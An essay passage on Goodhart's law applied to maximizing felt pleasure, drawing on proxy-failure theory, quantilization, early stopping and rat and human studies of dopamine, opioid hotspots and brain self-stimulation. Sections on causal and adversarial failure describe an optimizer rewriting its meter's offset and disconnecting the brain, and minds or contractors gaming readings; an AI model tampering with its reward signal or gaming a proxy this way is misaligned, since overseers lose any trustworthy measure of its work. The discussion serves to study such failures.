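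No prize in the laboratory experiment was larger than £3, so nobody has tested the equation on anything close to such a gamble. Rutledge and colleagues discuss a milder case. By their model, an airline could leave the average passenger happier by warning of a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay and then announcing a one-hour delay. They add that low expectations make people less happy until the outcome arrives, which limits the method. A builder who can edit minds could avoid this by lowering the expectation just before the reward. The data don't show whether a mind in permanent surprise would enjoy it, because everyone studied had a functioning memory and could look forward to things.

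The prediction error can be high without a person at all. Daswani and Leike define the happiness of a learning program as its temporal difference error,

$$r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{V}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $\hat{V}$ is the program's estimate of the rewards still to come, and $\gamma$ is now the factor by which it discounts the future. They prove that a program that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. To keep the number up, the builder has to stop the program from learning. If its estimate stays fixed at a value lower than the worst possible environment could justify, the error is positive at every step. With a reward of 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and an estimate stuck at minus one billion, the error is 100 million every time. A few lines of code in a loop can do this.

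Daswani and Leike would not call this program blissful. They set aside the question of whether anything is conscious, and they accept that the size of the number can't be compared between agents, although its sign can. They also note that such an agent would take no sensible actions. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) goes further and argues that emotions are manifestations of temporal difference processing. On that theory, the signal must also change what the agent is motivated to do, and the loop's signal does not. But a few more lines of code could add two possible actions and a rule for updating their values, and it is hard to believe that those lines would make a program that felt nothing feel ecstasy.

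The underlying problem is that all 18,420 players who rated their happiness were already able to feel something. Whatever makes a system a subject of experience did not vary among them, so a regression cannot estimate its effect. Leaving that factor out is safe in ordinary data, but it may be the only factor that matters in the loop.

### Saturation in brains

A living brain reaches physical limits long before a reading of 100 million. A drug has a limited number of receptors to occupy. At the dose that occupies half of them, doubling the dose raises occupancy to two thirds, and once 99 percent are occupied, further increases do almost nothing. Repeated exposure also causes tolerance, in which the same dose has a smaller effect because cells reduce their number of receptors or respond less to each one. If a builder measures the dose, that number can keep rising without limit while the drug's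 effect levels off and then shrinks.

Firing rates have a ceiling too. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, let rats hold down a lever to earn electrical pulses to a bundle of fibres in the brain. In their model, the neurons responsible for the reward fire once per pulse up to about 340 pulses per second, after which faster pulses have little effect. The strength of the reward levels off separately, as

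$$\frac{F^g}{F^g + F_{hm}^g},$$

where $F$ is the firing rate, $F_{hm}$ is the rate that gives half the maximum reward, and $g$ sets how steep the curve is. If $g$ is 3, doubling the rate from $F_{hm}$ raises the reward from 50 to 89 percent of its maximum, and doubling it again only brings it to 98 percent. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* explains that the total number of firings matters, whether they come from a few fast fibres or many slow ones. So a builder could get past the limit on single neurons by recruiting more of them, and would then meet the limit on the reward itself. These curves come from how hard rats work, so they may reflect "wanting" more than "liking".

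A plateau only wastes the builder's effort, but pushing harder can also do damage. Breton and colleagues had to keep the pulses slow enough to avoid disruptive side effects, such as forced movements. High doses of opioids suppress breathing, and an overstimulated cortex can go into seizure. A meter that counts spikes might read highest during a seizure.

Sometimes the signal takes on a different role at higher rates. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues used light to make rats' dopamine neurons fire in one-second bursts. At 20 pulses per second, close to the natural rate, the bursts helped rats learn which sounds predicted food but were a poor reward. Rats pressed a lever for them when one press was enough and largely gave up when it took five or ten. At 50 pulses per second, rats worked about as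 hard for the bursts as for sugar pellets, and a sound associated with the bursts made them press the matching lever. The main groups had only six and five rats, though the team repeated the 20-pulse result in new animals. Studying these neurons only at their natural rate would not have shown that they could serve as a reward at 50 pulses per second.

### Perhaps extreme states are extremely pleasant

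The dopamine result also suggests an objection. If a relation can change at the extremes, it can change for the better, so an unfamiliar state with a very high reading might be very pleasant. Natural selection presumably set the range of human pleasure by what helped people survive and reproduce, so greater pleasure may be possible. People report experiences far better than anything in their everyday lives. The fall in pleasure in Garrabrant's example also depends on the boundary being a circle. If the boundary were instead an ellipse stretched along the trend, following the contours of the correlated distribution, the mind with the highest possible reading of 5 would have a pleasure of 4.0, as the trend predicts.

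I think this objection shows that extremal failure is not inevitable, but it gives the builder little reason for confidence. A brain's parts work together within the range they evolved for. Pushing them outside it can break something in many more ways than it can improve the experience, so the builder needs evidence about the particular state.

If the builder raises the signal in small steps in someone who can still talk, a growing gap between the signal and the person's ratings suggests that the proxy is failing, provided the ratings haven't already reached the top of the scale. Knowing the mechanism also helps, because once pulses arrive faster than neurons can follow, extra pulses cannot add pleasure by that route. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* describes an overfed rat that tastes stronger and stronger sugar solutions. The signal for sweetness may keep rising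 while the signal for how good the sugar is levels off or falls. The builder would learn more by finding the second signal and checking whether it also rises than by measuring the first again. The tests that Millard and colleagues used can distinguish a reward from a mere teaching signal, but not "liking" from "wanting".

All these tests need a subject who can report, remember or act. If the extreme state removes those abilities, the builder can only ask the person afterwards, and someone who formed no memories of the state can't describe it. The loop of code can't be asked even afterwards, and whether it feels pleasure depends entirely on which theory of consciousness is right.

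### Quantilization

A builder who cannot test the proxy at extreme values could avoid them. One method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed. The builder starts from a distribution of options that seems safe, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but searching for the most extreme apple might turn up the rotten one.

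As with the builder's cut-off, no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, which limits the harm a bad one can do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the resulting guarantee. Suppose the proxy never underestimates the goal and overestimates it by at most $k$ on average across the starting distribution. Then among the chosen options

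$$E[G] \geq E[M] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the average overestimate is 0.01 units of pleasure, picking from the top 1 percent loses at most 1 unit. Picking from the top 0.01 percent could lose up to 100 units, so the guarantee is much weaker when the selection is strict.

In the circle example, a random pick from the top 1 percent has an average reading of about 2.7 and an average pleasure of about 2.1. The builder accepts roughly a third less pleasure than the 3.1 available where the trend meets the circle, and in return almost never ends up near the edge.

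Carey also shows that quantilization no longer gives the best guarantee if the proxy might underestimate the goal without limit, as it would if some extreme minds were far happier than their readings indicated. In Carey's experiments with three simple games, quantilizers did better on the true goal than programs that maximized the proxy outright. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

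*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For pleasure, the obvious choice is the set of minds and brain states on which people have checked the proxy. A random pick from the top 1 percent of those will be a very happy person, or a person at a very happy moment, but never hedonium. If the builder breeds from the top scorers to reach higher scores, later generations fall outside the trusted distribution, so the guarantee does not cover them.

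### Early stopping

Another method is to improve the proxy step by step and stop before the true reward begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show when to stop if the builder knows an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the builder divides the gain in the proxy by the distance moved. This ratio falls as the search runs into more boundaries, and the builder stops once it drops below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible value. For an angle of 37 degrees, whose sine is about 0.6, the builder stops when the ratio drops below 60 percent of that value. Past that point, at least one reward consistent with the angle limit would be falling.

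The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up this much because it guards against the worst goal the angle allows, when scores on most of the other allowed goals would still have been improving. If the true angle is larger than the builder thinks, the rule may give no protection.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by evaluating the true reward directly, for example with expert judgement, but no expert can directly evaluate felt pleasure. If the proxy goes wrong mainly in extreme minds, which is the case the builder needs the rule for, an estimate from ordinary minds would also tend to be too small. In practice the builder might have to stop at the last state in which the subject can still say how it feels.

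*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers limiting the amount of optimization as a general safety measure for AI but does not expect it to be worth the loss of performance. Such a limit looks more worthwhile for someone who wants to make people happier than they are now, since much of that gain lies within the range where people's reports can be used to check the proxy. Someone who wants hedonium would have to give up the project to stay within that range.

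## Causal failure: raising a correlate of pleasure without raising pleasure

Staying inside the range where people have checked the proxy gives no protection against causal failure. Plenty of ordinary minds have readings two standard deviations above average. If readings and pleasure have a correlation of 0.5, those minds are on average one standard deviation happier than usual. But if a builder takes an average mind and pushes its reading up to 2 in some way that leaves its feelings alone, the mind is no happier than before. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than found:

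$$E[G \mid M = 2] = 1, \qquad E[G \mid \mathrm{do}(M = 2)] = 0.$$

Garrabrant's test relies on the fact that a causal failure disappears when the builder only samples minds with high readings instead of producing them. The test needs natural examples of high readings, so a builder can apply it at a reading of 2 but not at a reading that no existing mind has. It also needs evidence about pleasure other than the meter's reading.

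Garrabrant's stock example of a causal error is eating caviar to become rich, with the remark that people usually avoid errors this naive. People have sometimes made such errors about pleasure, because it is much harder to see what causes what in a brain than to see that wealth leads to eating caviar.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by where the optimizer intervenes.

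The optimizer may act on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Suppose a sweet taste $X$ causes both pleasure and the release of some brain chemical, which the meter reads:

$$G = X + e_G, \qquad M = X + e_M.$$

Let $X$ have a variance of 3 across minds and each error a variance of 1, so that the correlation is 0.75. If the builder gives every mind the sweetest taste available, pleasure and readings both rise. But $X$ is now the same for every mind, so readings differ only because of $e_M$, which is unrelated to pleasure. A builder who then picks the mind with the highest reading out of a million gains about 4.9 more units on the meter but should expect no further gain in pleasure. This is the mildest of the three cases because the intervention itself raised pleasure. It can also happen to a builder who understands the causal structure perfectly but keeps using the meter afterwards.

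The optimizer may instead act on a step between the goal and the measure. Suppose the meter is a camera that scores smiles by detecting the facial muscle contractions that pleasure causes. A builder who runs a current through those muscles gets high scores from everyone, including people in pain. Researchers who steer a language model's internal activations and then ask how it feels run a similar risk, because the steering may act on a step between the model's state and its answer.

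Finally, the optimizer may set the measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the students' grades. For pleasure, suppose a program has to maximize the reading

$$M = aS + b,$$

where $S$ is a signal from a brain, $a$ is the gain of the amplifier and $b$ is a correction for background noise. In every study that validated the meter, $a$ was 1 and $b$ was 0. If the program can write to the memory that stores these settings, it can set $b$ to a billion. The reading then no longer depends noticeably on the brain, and the program could disconnect the brain to save power. It needs no concept of cheating to do this. A program that repeats whatever actions came before high readings will keep tampering once it has stumbled on it.

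One remedy is to have the program score its plans by their effects on the brain, as predicted by a model that it cannot change, instead of by the predicted reading. The program then gains nothing by changing $b$. But the model of what makes a brain happy is now the proxy, and the program will search for anything that the model wrongly scores as pleasure.

### Dopamine and the pleasure hypothesis

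Neuroscientists have made a causal error of this kind about pleasure, and they took decades to correct it. In the 1980s, most of them believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, credits Roy Wise with the clearest statement of the idea. Wise wrote that dopamine signals are "translated into the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". His evidence came from drugs that block dopamine receptors. Animals on these drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming, and Wise inferred that the food had lost its pleasure. Early doubters included John Salamone, who pointed out that moderate doses often made animals less willing to work for food without making them eat less.

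Berridge at first accepted Wise's hypothesis and expected to confirm it. He put tastes directly into rats' mouths and filmed their faces. Rats, apes and human babies lick rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. If dopamine caused the pleasure of sweetness, blocking it should have reduced the licking, but it did not.

Berridge and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of it never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). But their "liking" reactions were normal when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths. These reactions could still change in both directions, which suggests they were more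 than a fixed reflex. The rats learned to gape at a sweet taste after aversion training, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their "liking".

In the converse experiment, electrical stimulation that promotes dopamine release made rats eat eagerly but did not increase their "liking" of the food. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", usually in response to cues for a reward. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, a rat's dopamine stays high for an hour, but its efforts to get a reward surge when a cue appears and die down within about a minute of the cue's removal. So a builder who filled a brain with dopamine but left out the cues might not even produce much desire.

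Other measures of a rat's enjoyment give different results. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that a drug blocking one family of dopamine receptors also shortens the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. Defenders of the facial measure reply that licking depends on motivation as well as enjoyment, because a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains. This is a reasonable reply, since a rat doesn't have to approach anything when the taste is delivered directly into its mouth, but it means that the case against dopamine as a cause of pleasure in rats relies heavily on one measure. *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the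 effects of dopaminergic transmission* adds a little support from monkeys. Blocking dopamine receptors made them refuse more trials but did not change their preference for sucrose, although the experimenters tested this preference in only two animals.

### L-DOPA, amphetamine and Parkinson's disease

The human evidence matters because people can rate their own pleasure. Berridge reviews studies in which suppressing dopamine with drugs or special diets reduced people's desire for food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how much they liked them. The medication L-DOPA, which produces surges of dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Differences between people in how much dopamine amphetamine or L-DOPA releases predict how much each person wants more of the drug, but do little to predict how much each likes it.

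Parkinson's disease is a natural version of the rat experiment because it destroys dopamine neurons. Robinson and Berridge report that patients who seem apathetic towards food and other rewards still give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Some newer Parkinson's drugs provide the opposite test because they stimulate dopamine receptors directly. At least 15 percent of the patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex, which usually decline when doctors reduce the dose. These patients do not seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and many find the urges disturbing.

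Dopamine and pleasure aren't completely separate. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites a study in which amphetamine increased people's liking, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, could suppress the increase. Perhaps raising dopamine sometimes raises opioid activity, which then raises pleasure. If so, raising dopamine would be an indirect and unreliable way to raise pleasure.

In the simplest causal picture, a reward such as a milkshake causes pleasure along one path and dopamine release along another. People with high dopamine at dinner will therefore tend to be enjoying their food. But a pill that raises dopamine directly would leave the path to pleasure unchanged. A builder who had read only the correlational studies of the 1980s would have had good scientific reasons to maximize dopamine as a proxy for pleasure.

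### Rats and patients who stimulated their own brains

Wise's hypothesis also seemed to explain why rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains, a famous finding that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In one early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11. Some rats in such experiments pressed a lever until they were exhausted. People began to speak of pleasure centres, and anyone designing hedonium could easily use one as the template.

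Humans also stimulate their own brains when given the means. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19, whom he was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 experiment by Heath's group in which a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures worked a lever and a button while the researchers changed which electrode each one activated. They classed the electrodes as "rewarding" or "aversive", but "rewarding" could mean that the man enjoyed the stimulation or only that he sought it.

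Berridge reread the records of B-19 in 2004 and doubted that B-19 had enjoyed himself much. Gizmodo summarizes two reasons: B-19 never said that he felt great, and a real pleasure button should not need pressing every few seconds. The second reason is weak, because each press may have given only a short pulse, and people who are enjoying crisps also reach for another every few seconds. The first is better evidence, but according to BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath wondered at the time whether B-19 was simply bad at expressing his feelings, and nobody can now settle the question.

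*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the best-documented patient, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a case report that matches hers. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She begged for someone to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Over the last two years, she used it compulsively, had attacks of anxiety, and was almost completely inactive. She apparently said that the stimulation felt good, but also that it made her feel guilty and anxious.

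Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation increased her brain's use of glucose in both hemispheres. So two plausible measures of pleasure, glucose use and the number of times she reached for the dial, would have been high even as her life deteriorated. She might also have rated her pleasure highly at moments, so her case doesn't show that pleasure was absent, but it does show that the strength of her desire was a poor guide to how good her experience was overall.

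Other patients' reactions suggest what such electrodes do when first switched on. Berridge mentions a woman who, when doctors switched on an electrode near the dopamine system, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to embrace and kiss people. A man in Germany announced that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and went the next day. These reactions sound more like sudden desire that then settled on an object than like pleasure. But Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* discusses a 33-year-old German patient who wanted to choose how much euphoria his stimulation produced. Some electrodes probably do cause pleasure, perhaps because they also reach other circuits.

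The dispute matters most for animals, which can't describe their experience. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* defends the older reading of self-stimulation. It argues that if animals' work to activate or avoid stimulation of certain brain sites isn't evidence that they feel something, no credible experiment could ever reveal their feelings. This goes too far, since facial reactions offer another kind of evidence. People can also make choices without reporting any feeling. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave them no pleasure or arousal, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred pleasure from their choices would have been wrong, unless the users felt a pleasure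 that they could not report.

### Drugs that increase "liking"

Some correlates pass a causal test. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected three drugs into a small region at the base of the rat's forebrain that receives signals about smell. DAMGO activates mu-opioid receptors, orexin-A is a natural signalling peptide, and muscimol activates receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, rats received a weak sugar solution in the mouth for one minute, and researchers scored their reactions frame by frame. Each rat also received a drug-free injection on another day as a baseline.

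Thirteen rats received injections in the front inner part of the region and twelve in the front outer part, one or two millimetres away. The table gives their reactions as a percentage of the baseline.

| Drug | "Liking", inner part (13 rats) | "Disgust", inner part (13 rats) | "Liking", outer part (12 rats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMGO | 173% | 36% | 61% |
| Orexin-A | 183% | 49% | no significant change |
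| Muscimol | 198% | no significant change | no significant change |

All three drugs nearly doubled "liking" in the inner part, while DAMGO reduced it in the outer part. The evidence for this reduction is weaker, because the overall comparison of drugs in the outer part was not significant, even though DAMGO differed from the baseline. According to the abstract, DAMGO also increased "disgust" there, but the results report no statistically detectable change. The experiment used only one dose of each drug, so it does not show whether a larger dose would have increased "liking" further.

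Neuroscientists call sites like the inner part hedonic hotspots, and have found them in at least six structures, from the cortex to the brainstem. Each hotspot measures about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and Berridge extrapolates to about a cubic centimetre in a human. Hotspots respond to opioids, orexin and similar signals, but dopamine in a hotspot increases only "wanting".

The word "hotspot" can also refer to consumption rather than "liking". *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) defines its hotspot by how much mice consume. Using light to activate one type of neuron at the front of the shell made all 13 mice lick less at a spout of palatable food, while activating the same type further back had no significant average effect. This is good causal evidence about eating, but it does not show whether the food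 tasted better or worse. A builder who collected every published hotspot would therefore get a mixture of circuits for enjoyment and circuits for consumption.

### Tiling matter with hotspots

The experiments give several reasons to expect that hedonium would not work if a builder filled each litre with a million rat-sized hotspots, each about one cubic millimetre, and bathed them all in DAMGO.

Murata and Berridge saw no "liking" reactions when they watched the rats between the injection and the sugar. Enhancement required both the drug and the taste, so the researchers define it as an increase in reactions to a taste and don't claim that the drugs create pleasure from nothing. An isolated hotspot has no taste to enhance. The rats might still have had a diffuse good feeling before the sugar arrived that didn't show on their faces. But the experiment gives no evidence of such a feeling, so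 someone who built an isolated hotspot to produce pleasure would be betting that it exists.

A hotspot also seems to need other hotspots to increase "liking". In experiments Berridge describes, stimulating one hotspot while suppressing another failed to increase "liking", although it could still increase "wanting". In separate rats, Murata and Berridge found signs that DAMGO in the inner part activated two more distant hotspots, but neither increase remained statistically significant after correction for the 22 regions they compared. Only the increase in the ventral tegmental area, where dopamine neurons are located, did. The suppression experiments are therefore the stronger evidence that hotspots work as a network.

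Ordinary enjoyment needs fewer hotspots than enhanced enjoyment. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, only damage to the hotspot in the ventral pallidum abolishes normal "liking" of sweetness and replaces it with "disliking". A builder looking for the smallest unit of pleasure might therefore keep that hotspot and leave out some of the others, giving up the ability to amplify enjoyment. But nobody has tested the hotspot outside a brain.

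What the unit needs besides a pleasure circuit depends partly on what pleasure is. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* describes a "bolt-on" view, on which listening to music or having a drink becomes pleasant because a common pleasure circuit adds its activity to the experience. The rival "dissimilarity" view denies that all pleasures share such a circuit. The article judges that the evidence so far favours a common substrate. The builder would then need only one circuit, but on the bolt-on view there must still be an experience for that circuit to make pleasant. If the experience has to include a sweet taste, a subject who tastes it and several cooperating hotspots, the unit would be more like a small brain than a cubic millimetre of tissue. Bostrom's imagined AI, which simulates reward circuitry without perception, might therefore leave out the experience that the circuitry makes pleasant.

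### "Liking" is also a proxy

All the rat experiments measure "liking" by counting tongue protrusions and paw licks in response to sugar. A builder who maximized this count could stimulate the nerves to the tongue, intervening on a step between pleasure and licking. Murata and Berridge's injections are unlikely to work this way, because they produced no licking without sugar, and DAMGO and orexin-A also reduced "disgust" reactions. A drug that simply made rats more active should have increased both kinds of reaction.

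Berridge, however, uses "liking" in quotation marks for a core reaction that may occur with or without conscious pleasure, and gives evidence that the two can occur separately in people. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after happy faces, and less after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that emotion is always a conscious feeling, that verbal report is the best evidence for it, and that animals may react without feeling anything. Berridge answers that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard.

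Berridge seems right about the double standard, but the builder's problem remains. The rat experiments show that some interventions change a reaction that normally goes with pleasure. To conclude that felt pleasure changed too, we have to assume that the reaction and the feeling still go together after the intervention. Human experiments make this assumption more plausible for opioids. Buchel and colleagues reduced people's pleasure by blocking opioid receptors, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites a study in which morphine increased people's ratings of liking and naltrexone lowered them. The same drugs changed how hard people would work for a reward, so opioids also affect "wanting".

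### What an intervention test can establish

A builder who wants to avoid the mistake Wise's followers made about dopamine can copy these experiments. The procedure is to raise the proxy by the method the builder intends to use, then check whether another sign of pleasure rises with it. Blocking the proxy should lower that sign, and giving the same dose a short distance away should have a different effect. Passing these tests is better evidence than a correlation. The opioid hotspots pass them, but dopamine fails in most of the experiments.

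However, passing the test validates only a particular intervention in a particular setting. Murata and Berridge tested one dose in intact rats with sugar in their mouths. Repeated injections cause scarring that weakens the drugs' effects, so even in rats they could not have tested many doses at one site. A larger dose again risks extremal failure, and a mind without a mouth is a different setting.

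A successful test also doesn't make the meter safe to maximize. Suppose a meter reads activity in the ventral pallidum, and the test shows that DAMGO in the olfactory tubercle raises both this activity and "liking". A seizure, a loose electrode or a new gain setting might also raise the reading, and the test provides no evidence that these would raise "liking". An optimizer told to maximize the reading by any available means has no reason to choose DAMGO over them.

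### Why the cheapest route tends to bypass feeling

Suppose there is one way to raise the reading through pleasure and there are $n$ ways to raise it without pleasure. If their costs were random draws from the same distribution, the route through pleasure would be the cheapest with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With nine bypasses, the chance is 10 percent. It falls further each time an optimizer finds a new bypass, and the builder who designed the meter has usually thought of only a few of them.

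Raising a meter's reading directly is probably easier than raising it by producing pleasure. Pleasure affects the meter through a chain of steps, and an optimizer can intervene at any step after the feeling. Producing the feeling requires everything the feeling depends on, while intervening later requires only the last part of the chain. With a physical sensor, that part might be a single number in memory.

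The brain has a similar imbalance between desire and enjoyment. In the nucleus accumbens of rats, opioid stimulation increases "wanting" throughout the medial shell but "liking" only in a hotspot of about a cubic millimetre. Someone who tried injection sites at random and kept those that made rats eat more would mostly keep sites outside the hotspot. Berridge calls the "liking" system small and fragile and the "wanting" system large and robust, so any proxy that rises with motivation will usually be easier to raise by increasing motivation alone than by increasing pleasure. Businesses that profit from cravings can exploit the same imbalance.

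The optimizer might still use several routes at once if each takes more effort per unit the further it is pushed. Suppose that raising the reading by $x$ units takes $5x^2$ units of effort through pleasure and $0.5x^2$ through a bypass. The optimizer gets the largest gain from a fixed amount of effort by equalizing the effort needed for the next unit on both routes, so one eleventh of the total gain comes through pleasure. Pleasure increases, but the reading overstates the increase elevenfold. Tampering with a stored number doesn't get harder in this way, because writing a billion takes about as much effort as writing ten. Once the optimizer can tamper with the number, it has no reason to put any effort into pleasure.

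Maximizing a correlate of pleasure can sometimes raise pleasure too. If an optimizer can only choose what to serve for dinner, serving better food may well be the easiest way to raise people's ratings. A builder can try to create this situation by locking the sensor and allowing only levers that have passed an intervention test, at doses already tried. These restrictions would rule out the known causal failures and could make some meals more enjoyable. They would also prevent the optimizer from inventing new kinds of minds, because a new mind has new levers, and nobody can test them against felt pleasure without first deciding which of the mind's reactions count as signs of feeling.

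## Adversarial failure: other agents make the proxy high where pleasure is absent

Locking the sensor and allowing only tested levers restrain the builder's own optimizer, but not anyone else. A supplier may want to get rid of certain minds, a contractor may want to be paid, and a mind may want the builder to keep it running. Each has a reason to make readings high, whether or not pleasure is high.

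Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases into two groups. In adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own aims exploits a measure that it knows the builder will use. In cobra effects, the builder creates the motive by rewarding high readings.

### A supplier who knows how the builder will choose

Adversarial misalignment is close to what the social scientist Donald Campbell described. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes that some scholars dispute that Goodhart had the idea first, and Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably did.

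Their model of Campbell's law gives the builder (the regulator, $R$) and the supplier (the agent, $A$) a goal and a measure each:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

The builder's measure is pleasure plus an error $X$, as before. The supplier multiplies its own goal by $X$ and sends only minds for which the product is high.

Suppose the supplier wants the builder to end up with minds loyal to the supplier. Half of all minds are loyal ($G_A = 1$) and half are not ($G_A = -1$). The meter overestimates the pleasure of half of all minds by one standard deviation ($X = 1$) and underestimates the rest by the same amount ($X = -1$). Neither loyalty nor the meter's error depends on how happy a mind is. The supplier ships the loyal minds that the meter overestimates and the disloyal minds that it underestimates, which are the minds with $G_A \cdot X = 1$.

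Half of the shipment is loyal, so a builder who inspects it sees nothing unusual. The builder then keeps the minds with readings at least 2 standard deviations above average. About 16 percent of the overestimated minds pass, but only 0.1 percent of the underestimated ones, so 99 percent of the minds the builder keeps are loyal. The supplier's sorting achieved nothing until the builder's own selection completed it. (The trick stays hidden only if the meter's errors average zero. The paper states the result for a normal error with any mean, but if the meter overestimated most minds, the shipment would contain a visible excess of loyal ones.)

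The supplier needed to know the meter's errors, but it never altered a mind or touched the meter. In this version the builder loses no pleasure, because loyalty is unrelated to pleasure. If the loyalty came from anxiety, the minds the builder keeps would also be somewhat less happy.

### Paying for readings

The cobra effect is named after a story from colonial India, where British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the payment changes the agent's goal from $G_{A_0}$ to $G_{A_0} + M_R$, so the agent now cares about the builder's reading as well as its original goal. It then looks for a cause of high readings that the builder ignored, perhaps because that cause had never varied, just as nobody farmed cobras before the reward.

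*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared the plague offered a reward for each dead rat. The corpses piled up, so the officials began to pay one cent per tail instead. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

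A builder who pays contractors for measured pleasure could expect something similar. Suppose a structure that triggers the detector and feels one unit of pleasure costs £10 to make, while a hollow structure, which triggers the detector equally well but feels nothing, costs £1. The contractors start with £1 million between them. After each round, the builder divides another £1 million equally among all the units the detector has counted, and each contractor spends its share making more of the same design. In the first round, one thousandth of the money goes into hollow structures, perhaps by mistake.

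| Round | Money spent on hollow structures | Units of measured pleasure | Units of felt pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100,900 | 99,900 |
| 2 | 1% | 108,900 | 99,000 |
| 3 | 9% | 181,900 | 90,900 |
| 4 | 50% | 550,200 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 91% | 918,300 | 9,100 |
| 6 | 99% | 991,100 | 990 |

The ratio of spending on hollow units to spending on genuine ones rises tenfold each round, because a pound buys ten times as many hollow units. By the sixth round, measured pleasure has risen almost tenfold and felt pleasure has fallen by 99 percent. The builder would probably regard this as a great success, especially since the price of a unit has fallen from £9.91 to £1.01. The makers of genuine structures shrink because they can't cover their costs, even though no contractor in the example changes its design or lies. If contractors also copied their most profitable rivals, hollow structures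 would take over faster.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about where this process ends. Suppose that every feature of the world costs something to provide and that the proxy increases with some features but ignores others. Whoever maximizes the proxy then drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on it could raise the proxy instead. Here the ignored feature is feeling, which costs £9 a unit. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens, or whether the result is worse than the starting point, since that depends on how bad the lowest value is. For hollow structures, the lowest value is an absence of pleasure. It would be worse if the cheapest structure that triggered the detector happened to suffer.

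### Proxy failure without a cheat

John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when two conditions are both met: something rewards or selects agents according to the proxy, and there are many ways to produce it that are at least partly independent of the goal. They expect the proxy and the goal to diverge more often in systems with more complicated causes, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. An "agent" in their theory is anything that competes on the proxy, even if it has no intentions and does nothing.

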